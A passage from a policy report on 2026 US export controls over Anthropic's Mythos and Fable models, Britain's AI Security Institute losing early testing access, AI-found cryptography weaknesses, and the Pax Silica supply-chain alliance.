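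The first half of the pattern is official policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that in the same weeks as the Anthropic dispute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI opportunity and dismissed pursuing home-grown AI infrastructure as "backward and counterproductive". A country that follows Helberg's advice becomes a customer for Fable and organizes its offices' work around it.

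The second half rests on what the government did. The executive order invites developers to choose a model's early users together with federal officials, after the government has examined the model itself. The clearest evidence came on 1 July, when foreign users could again pay for Fable 5 but only selected Americans had access to Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, so the government was in effect deciding who could use it with fewer safeguards. A plausible reason is that selling Fable 5 brings in money and spreads American technology, while restricting Mythos 5 preserves a lead in finding and exploiting software flaws.

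Hurel is less inclined to call it a sudden change. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared it with chosen partners because it feared disinformation, and Hurel regards the Mythos release as a more developed form of the same practice. She worries that governments now decide questions of access as matters of national security, among a small group of people and by criteria that outsiders cannot see. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under a published law, whereas an American official uses a classified threshold to decide which models the new framework covers. An ally left off the list of trusted partners can neither find out which test it failed nor appeal.

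Selective access at the top fairly describes the policy the administration had reached by July, but the evidence that it planned this outcome is weak. The 12 June letter also removed Fable 5, which the administration's export policy needs allies to buy, and Americans lost access to it too. A government carefully sorting the world into tiers would be unlikely to start that way. The US Treasury had also helped Japan obtain Mythos Preview ten days before the letter, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September. For most of the summer, allies suffered at least as much from improvisation as from strategy.

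### The government's defence

According to Bracy, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. David Sacks, who had objected to the spring expansion, now called the problem serious but easy to resolve and said that Anthropic had to act next. The speed of the reversal gives some support to the officials' account. If the administration had wanted to keep the models from foreigners permanently, it would not have released Fable 5 worldwide in less than three weeks.

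Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order more fully before a House committee in July. Members asked about reports that a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the department could issue such a letter without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This allows quick action in an emergency, but it also means that the State Department, which is responsible for relations with allies, did not have to approve an order that cut all of them off.

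Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts, and it said its own tests showed that weaker models sold to the public could do what had alarmed officials. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But even if the government was right about the danger, Kessler's testimony does not explain why the letter reached so far. A risk that the models would leak to Chinese or Russian intelligence is a reason to check new customers carefully and perhaps to pause sales for a few days, but a much weaker reason to withhold Mythos 5 from a close ally's cyber agency after the department had cleared more than 100 American institutions.

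Kessler also told the committee that developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if those companies did not follow the path in the executive order. This may be the most important part of the testimony for allies. A developer that ignores the voluntary framework risks suddenly losing its foreign customers, so it will probably consult Washington before giving an ally early access to a new model, even if no rule requires it.

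### The warning about Chinese models

Critics of the cut-off warned that it would drive other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A ministry that runs such a model on its own servers can keep using it even if Washington or Beijing orders access cut off. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" after the Anthropic order. Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce Department official, compared the danger to the spread of Huawei, the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment many countries bought because it was cheap. Chinese suppliers can offer the models, and often the infrastructure to run them, for little or nothing.

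Hurel illustrates this demand with Singapore's national AI programme, which is building on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and with Huawei's marketing of the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Hurel does not attribute these choices to the June order, and few of these customers belong to an American alliance. Treaty allies in Europe reacted to the order mostly by calling for their own models and data centres. Their security services would also be reluctant to rely on Chinese software, even if they could inspect and host it themselves.

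An open-weight model is a poor replacement for Mythos. Hurel notes that such models have nearly caught up on some cybersecurity tests, but that the closed American models were still the most skilled at exploiting flaws. The warning is more convincing for ordinary work such as translating documents or writing routine software, where a cheaper model from a few months ago is often good enough. The administration wants American companies to win this broad market, but by switching off Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, it gave even customers who never needed the most dangerous capabilities a reason to keep a Chinese or domestic model in reserve.

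A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, said governments would probably join American initiatives, use American systems where they could, and "build around what we can't". Bhadelia has a commercial reason to say this, since Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, but the EU's conduct that summer fit the prediction. In the week after it signed up to Pax Silica, the EU was negotiating for Mythos, using a cyber model from OpenAI in the meantime, and insisting that its own laws were not negotiable.

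### Whether allied organisations qualify in December

By December 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the general public and accepting applications from security teams for Mythos 5.2. Export controls do not appear to exclude allied applicants. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick's notice of 30 June ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models" in general. ENISA's use of Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic will admit a foreign public body. An allied organisation can qualify in principle, but it has no right to access or to the newest version.

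Lutnick told Anthropic that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if the company failed to keep its commitments. A hospital network in Canada or a power company in Japan could therefore meet every condition Anthropic sets and still lose access to Mythos because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

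## Britain's AI Security Institute and early access to models

Britain has had access to some American frontier models before almost any other foreign country, although no British-owned company makes one (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned). The government got this early access by offering to test the models. Its AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023, examines new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before they go on sale. In the first half of 2026, it had early access to Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, and Fable 5. In September, the White House asked developers to delay the British testers' access.

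### How Britain became a tester

Britain set up the institute after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where developers and governments agreed on testing, according to The Straits Times. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan. Funding matters a lot in this work because people who can judge whether a model would help an attacker can usually earn more at AI developers.

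Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models. Typically, a developer gives the testers access to a nearly finished model over the internet and keeps the weights. The testers set it tasks of known difficulty, such as breaking into a practice network, and count how many it completes. They also try to write prompts that get around the model's safeguards. If they succeed, the developer can fix the weakness before launch.

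In April 2024 the institute signed a memorandum with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists commitments to test advanced models jointly and to share research, model access and expert staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the two bodies would "work seamlessly with each other". They tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release, and UK AISI published the evaluation in December 2024. In July 2025 UK AISI published the results of a wider international exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

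A memorandum of understanding records what the signatories intend and usually creates no legal duties. The institutes promised to share access to models, but neither owned one, so each could share only the access that a developer allowed.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), meanwhile built up its own access. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute major new models before and after their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the arrangement and that the government had updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech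 Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. British testers can still catch problems that American testers miss, but American officials no longer need foreign expertise to get a model tested.

### What a developer gains from a foreign test

The institute earns its access by telling developers about the weaknesses it finds and by publishing some of its results and methods, which also help governments that have no testers of their own. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, chemistry and biology. One of its main results, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, is that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half two years later. Some models also completed tasks that had previously required a decade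 of human experience. Mythos has since well surpassed these results, but any single developer would find it hard to produce such a record because its competitors won't give it their unreleased models.

A developer has several reasons to want such a test from a foreign government. State testers can draw on secret knowledge of how hostile agencies attack networks, which a company can't easily obtain. Repairing a safeguard before launch is also much cheaper than withdrawing a product, as Anthropic had to do when the June order took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. And customers have more reason to believe a government's verdict than a company's own. But the British tests of Fable 5 had limited influence on the US government, since the Commerce Department still imposed its controls.

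Early access also carries risks for the developer. Testers may leak details of an unannounced product, delay its launch or publish an embarrassing result. A voluntary arrangement keeps these risks small, because a developer that dislikes how one test went can decline to submit its next model. This gives the institute's staff some reason to be tactful in public about what they find, though they could be blunter if the institute had a legal right to the models.

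### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Stan traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. President Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before Politico's report.

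The American official cited security, telling Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were safe before partners received the models. The official also said that the United States went first "because they're American companies" and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The government's 30-day head start in the June executive order was based on a similar idea.

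Launch schedules can make going second a large loss. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to sell it from 1 October. If American reviewers take their full 30 days, the British testers receive the model on launch day. They can still study it, but their findings will come too late to change what the public gets. They would get two weeks with the model before launch only if the developer postponed the launch or the Americans finished early, and Britain can't make either of them do so.

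The security reason is stronger for some models than for others. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names three that the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once these were on public sale, withholding them from a few vetted British civil servants did little to protect American systems. The reason applies better to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of the month only to selected American organisations. Someone who obtained it early might have found flaws that American defenders had not yet repaired.

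Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which launched on 22 September, and Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear from the reports whether it held back GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

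Neither company was legally required to comply, but after the June cut-off, a developer would have needed a very good reason to refuse. The EU's agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so Britain's three years of testing American models had not earned it better treatment than the EU in this case.

The White House soon changed its mind. According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. The same article links the decision to a softer American position on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

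It is unclear what persuaded Washington to reverse the ban. Officials may have decided that they wanted the British results, or Burnham's government may have complained effectively. The reversal removed the US government's objection, but developers remained as free to refuse to submit models as they had been in 2023. It is unclear whether the institute has tested a new model before release since the reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, so the British government may end up campaigning against his administration's policy while its testers need that administration's tolerance.

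### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two months later, Britain learned something important from American models that were not on sale. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233. Finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes some searching, and ordinary computers can't do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A mathematical weakness in the encryption is a shortcut that makes the hard calculation easier.

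In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, which may or may not be based on multiplication. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

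The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no other government. The public first heard on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. British and Japanese diplomatic cables face the same danger, so every week that an ally keeps sending secrets with encryption its partner knows is weak, adversaries can collect more messages to read later.

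Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He did not identify the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". Burnham's office said it agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

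Britain is the only ally publicly known to have received such a briefing, though Canada and the other Five Eyes members may well have been briefed too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own notice, *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), on 5 December, but any agency could have written one after reading the NSA's public warning. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members are outside Five Eyes and have no equivalent membership to rely on.

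### A finding is less than the model that made it

The American government shared a finding with Britain, but there is no public sign that anyone shared the models. The advantage of a finding is that nobody can take it back. The NCSC will still know about this weakness if Washington and London fall out next year, whereas Britain could lose a testing account overnight.

But British cryptographers could learn more from having the model than from being told a single finding. They could use it to examine systems that no American has a reason to examine, such as encryption designed for British military radios. They could also see how much time, compute and expert help the model needed to find a weakness. If it took an afternoon, a Chinese model might find the same weakness within months; if it took weeks of expert guidance and enormous compute, Britain would have longer. Britain needs such an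 estimate to decide how fast to replace its encryption, and without the model it has to rely on someone else's.

For now the NCSC has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that the discovery should end any idea that the dates were optional, and that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what their models did, have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That may be because a company is easier to convert than a country, but an ally might still wonder whether the companies know something that would persuade it to move faster.

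Buying the models once they go on sale is unlikely to close the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a British researcher with an ordinary subscription will probably be refused help on this subject.

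Anthropic had handled another result more openly that same week. On 30 November, after showing the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security systems, so publishing it was fairly safe and let experts in every allied country check it at the same time. Publishing a weakness in algorithms already in use would also help attackers, so somebody has to choose which governments to tell, and in December Washington made that choice.

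The choice is delicate because an unrepaired weakness can also be used for spying. Whitehouse expected that exploiting this one would remain "the domain of national security", meaning that intelligence agencies could do it and criminals could not. The NSA's briefing may therefore have given Britain a capability as well as a warning. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has worked with the NSA and its predecessors since the 1940s. That relationship explains the briefing better than the AI Security Institute's skill does, and the institute has no known part in the affair. Another country probably wouldn't get similar briefings by copying the institute.

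Washington also kept control of the public message. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of mixed warnings, during which the price of Bitcoin plunged, before the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm fears. Until then, British officials had to reassure their own public with only what Washington was willing to let them say.

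### How secure Britain's place is

Several facts support the view that the institute's expertise has secured its access. It has kept that access, with interruptions, under three British prime ministers and two American presidents. It was testing Mythos Preview while finance ministers in other countries were still asking how to get it. When the White House shut the institute out, the exclusion became public on 24 September and was over by 11 October. The institute also tests one model at a time, so a developer that wants its next model tested has a reason to stay on good terms.

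That reason is only as strong as the developer's need for British testing. If Britain stopped testing, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose a capable reviewer that costs them very little, but they could still launch their models, with CAISI and private firms to check them. The institute would lose much of its purpose if the companies stopped sharing. The September decision came from a White House office worried about American networks, and nothing suggests that the quality of British testing affected it. Britain's skill wins it friends among the people who build and evaluate models, but those people did not make that decision.

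British experts had warned of this before it happened. In July, researchers told members of parliament that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A day later, the House of Commons science committee warned in a report that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies. Congress had set a precedent in 1946, when it cut British scientists off from American atomic research even though they had helped develop the wartime bomb.

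Parliament could make testing a legal condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. That would end developers' freedom to refuse, but it would not bind the US government. If Washington again told a company to withhold a model from British testers, the company could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain, and British users would lose access to it. The threat of lost sales would be stronger if the European Union, with its much larger market, applied the same rule.

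A more modest remedy would be to test alongside the Americans. The 2024 memorandum provided for joint tests, and the two institutes tested o1 jointly. If British staff took part in the American review from its first day, Washington could insist on seeing every model first without excluding them. But the most sensitive American tests are now classified and under the NSA's control. British testers would probably need to join that process, and GCHQ is better placed than the institute to request this.

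## Pax Silica and the supply of chips, minerals and machines

Britain offered skill in testing, which American agencies increasingly have themselves. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply the machines, materials and parts needed for every advanced AI chip, and the United States cannot yet make enough of these at home. Since December 2025 the State Department has been bringing such suppliers into a group called Pax Silica. A country that American AI depends on might expect assured access to American models in return, so the wording of what the members have signed is important.

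### One chip and the countries behind it

Engineers in California use mostly American software to design the Nvidia processors that fill American AI data centres. Nvidia has no factory that could make them, so it sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others. By common industry estimates, TSMC produces about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, though it relies on American arms.

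TSMC makes chips on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make roughly half the world's supply. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and Japanese firms sell around nine-tenths of the photoresist used for the finest patterns. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit onto the coating, and other machines, many of them American or Japanese, etch that pattern into the wafer. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers over several months.

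Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the smallest features on chips. Inside each machine, a laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, producing extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus this light onto the wafer. One machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest cost far more. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography business, never brought a competing extreme ultraviolet machine to market. ASML makes much of the light source in San Diego, which helps bring the machines under American export law.

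The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In 2025 the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of this memory, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. TSMC joins the memory and the processor in a single package. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes almost all of the insulating film used in the package's base.

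Almost every step of the supply chain uses minerals, including copper for wiring, gallium for power electronics and rare earths for the magnets in precision motors. Many countries have the ores, but China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium. Australia mines rare earths and Chile is the largest producer of copper, so both can help reduce dependence on China. Without their own refineries, however, they may still have to send their ore there.

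Market share is only a rough guide to how hard a step is to replace. Korea has a very large share of the high-bandwidth memory market, but Micron already makes the product and could expand. Samsung and Intel can manufacture advanced processors, although Nvidia would have to redesign its chip for their factories, which would probably take more than a year. Photoresist is a small part of a chip's cost, but a factory tunes its whole process to one recipe and needs months to approve another. ASML's machines have no substitute, though if deliveries stopped, the machines already in Taiwan and Arizona would keep working as long as ASML serviced them. The technology for refining minerals is old and well understood, but it is hard to find someone to pay for a new refinery that Chinese competitors can undercut.

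### From seven signatories to about 25

The first Pax Silica summit was held in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In Fortune (2025), Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, explained the choice of countries by what they contribute: Japan and South Korea are central to advanced chipmaking, Australia has minerals, Britain brings standards-setting and intelligence ties, and Israel brings high-end AI and defence technology.

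The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places hardest to replace, did not sign. The Netherlands joined the early discussions, while Taiwan had only guest status, as did Canada and the EU. Counts of the founders conflict partly because Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which had taken part but not yet signed.

Qatar and the UAE signed on to Pax Silica in January 2026, and India, Sweden and Finland followed. The Philippines joined on 16 April. On the same day, the State Department outlined the initiative's first infrastructure project, an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres at New Clark City, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The Philippines, a treaty ally that supplies minerals rather than machines, has so far been promised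 industrial investment in return.

The best-supported figures for Pax Silica's membership are 24 signatories at the end of June 2026, after the second summit on 25 and 26 June, and 25 by August, the number in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Sources disagree on both the number of new members at the summit and the resulting total. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, but the State Department's own list had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Most reports put the new total at 24. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* also gives 24 but names only 21, including the EU. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) lists Chile and Panama among that week's new members,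 which brings the names to 23. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan", or 26 in all. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how sources count the EU and Taiwan, which are not ordinary states.

The EU's entry was the most contested. The European Commission signed for the whole bloc on 25 June, arguing in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that stronger chip supply chains would help European business and contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". France had opposed joining. Tao, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Global Times has an obvious interest in printing this, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also mentions the French opposition and treats it as a sign of how divided Europe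 is.

### What the founding text promises

The full text of the December declaration appears with the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). It mentions frontier models once, in a list of technologies on which the signatories "encourage efforts to partner". The list places "frontier foundation models" between software applications and network equipment.

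A later sentence is closer to a promise. It says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology that is shaping the AI economy, which presumably includes frontier models. But this commits them only to try, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner or specify which version of a model that partner should get, how soon, or at what price. Washington could meet this commitment by letting American companies sell last year's models. It could probably also defend the June cut-off as a brief exception to its efforts to provide access.

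The language on protection is just as soft. The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies from undue access or control. In practice this clause has more force than the one on access, because the policies already exist. The United States has extensive export controls and officials to enforce them, and under American pressure the Dutch government has since 2019 kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. American officials can cite specific rules when they want a partner to tighten its controls. No member has a comparable policy that entitles a partner to a model, so a partner that wants Mythos can cite only a shared wish.

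Neither clause is enforceable. The Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to Tao. Even a binding declaration would not by itself have guaranteed access, because the State Department signed it but Anthropic and OpenAI hold the models.

### The June summit, two weeks after the cut-off

Thirty-five countries and regions signed a separate text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The press sometimes gives this number as Pax Silica's membership, but about ten of these governments had not signed the original declaration.

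The signatories of the June statement express a "desire to pursue" an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, says the statement is about wider access to AI, more development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. MLex emphasises what governments gave up by committing to policies for growth over strict regulation. That commitment would help American developers, who would face fewer obstacles abroad. The signatories got encouragement to adopt AI, but no assurance that a particular model will be available.

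Thirteen days after the June order to Anthropic, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". When The National asked him about Anthropic, he did not answer directly. But he described a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models", which he said was meant to keep friends and partners from being attacked or compromised.

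This is a reasonable argument for a limited release but a poor one for the June order, which took Mythos 5 away from allied defenders as well. The day after Helberg spoke, only American organisations got it back.

"Ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", a State Department representative told The National, adding that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". The representative treated the cut-off as consistent with the coalition's purpose and did not mention the partners' access.

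Helberg had also been arguing against countries that wanted more independence. According to Brussels Report (2026), he told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. He thought the UN's idea would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments. The economic point is sound, since twenty national copies of a mediocre model would waste a lot of money, but it is harder to accept for a government that has just seen the model it relied on disappear overnight.

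### The draft letter on conflicting memberships

Duplication came up again on August 14, when Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI opportunity statement. Brookings describes the draft in some detail. In it, the department calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and tells governments they cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

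The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. If members are going to discuss which technologies to guard and where their supply chains are weak, Washington understandably won't want one of them to belong to a rival Chinese organisation.

Brookings is more concerned that the draft never mentions China, so a joint European, Japanese and Korean effort to train models could also count as duplicative. Governments then have to ask whether they can belong to Pax Silica and still build a capacity of their own. The draft's wording is a little narrower than this reading, because it covers only initiatives that both overlap with Pax Silica and have conflicting expectations. A shared laboratory for training models might be allowed, but a scheme requiring hospitals and railways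 to buy from allied suppliers, which is the kind Brookings recommends, might not be. Helberg gave the broader reading some support when he complained about duplicative investment without mentioning a Chinese organisation.

But the letter is weak evidence of settled policy. The draft has no date, Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it, and the department declined to comment. It is also strange that a letter about the duties of Pax Silica members was addressed to some who had never signed the Pax Silica Declaration as well. The letter does show that someone in the department was considering asking allies for an exclusive commitment without, as far as Brookings reports, offering them anything new in return.

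### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed a longer text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's release lists nine partners of the United States: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The caption to a State Department photograph in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same nine countries and the United States. Some reports give eight partners, possibly because headlines such as *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) count India separately.

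The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories committed to work together to protect both, and called for stronger enforcement of national policies against undue access.

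The definition of a sensitive technology clearly covers both a chipmaking recipe from Korea and a frontier model that can break into computer networks. A partner of the United States has therefore signed a text that supports guarding such models more tightly, and nothing in the definition prevents the United States from withholding them from that partner. Access received much less attention. According to Times of Oman, which quotes the department's release at length, the signatories stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", a phrase that leaves each government to judge what benefits it.

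The declaration also proposes five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chain cooperation, secure ports and logistics hubs, and the security of AI. An ally could try to bring up access to models in the adoption or security group, but that is not the stated task of either.

The duties to protect technology are still far from a joint system of export controls. The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding export regime, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. According to the same report, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, though some EU members feared that the proposed rules were broad enough to limit Europe's control over its own technology policy. The ten original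 signatories include neither the Netherlands, home to the maker of the essential chipmaking machine, nor Taiwan, home to the main chip manufacturer.

Funding has lagged behind the declarations. The State Department announced in March that it planned to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it invited bids on a contract worth up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo passing through Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract. Even the full $300 million would buy perhaps one or two of ASML's chipmaking machines.

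### Whether membership binds Washington too

The best case for joining Pax Silica rests on American developers' dependence on foreign suppliers. They cannot train their next models without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. Brookings argues that this dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint, and advises allies to make it more visible without turning it into a threat. Whether allies could credibly withhold supplies is a separate question. Regular meetings also let Japanese or Korean officials explain what a sudden cut-off would damage before Washington orders one. Members gain some protection against China whatever happens to their access to frontier AI, because a shortage of refined gallium would hurt factories in Nagoya as well as data centres in Virginia. Bean accepts that critics find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers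 it the best placed of its kind.

The two kinds of dependence take effect at very different speeds, though. The June order took effect in about 90 minutes. Stopping deliveries of lithography machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, and ASML would lose revenue from the first day. The suppliers are also private companies with American customers and shareholders, and they often use American parts. Brookings notes that Commerce Department rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. An ally therefore doesn't fully control the supplies it is supposed to be offering.

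Pax Silica may weaken its members' position if it succeeds. It is meant to find more trusted suppliers for every step, so that no single failure can stop production. This makes the group safer but each supplier easier to replace. A Korean memory maker has less influence once Micron has built more factories, and an Australian mine has less once the Philippines and Kazakhstan have opened theirs. ASML is the exception for now. Elcano argues that Europe wastes some of the influence ASML gives it because it has no cohesive industrial policy for chips, and that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage.

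Membership of Pax Silica has not predicted access to models either. Of the fourteen countries reportedly admitted to Anthropic's Mythos programme in early June, only Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Sweden are known to have signed the declaration before that month's summit. Organisations in Canada and Switzerland got the model although neither country had joined. Israel and Singapore, both founding signatories, were not on the list, though the list was incomplete.

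Singapore's experience since then is the clearest sign of how little the commitments restrain Washington. Singapore signed the first declaration in December 2025 and the San Francisco text on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the Commerce Department's new licence rule for advanced chips took effect for Singapore and other countries.

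## Data centres offered in exchange for access

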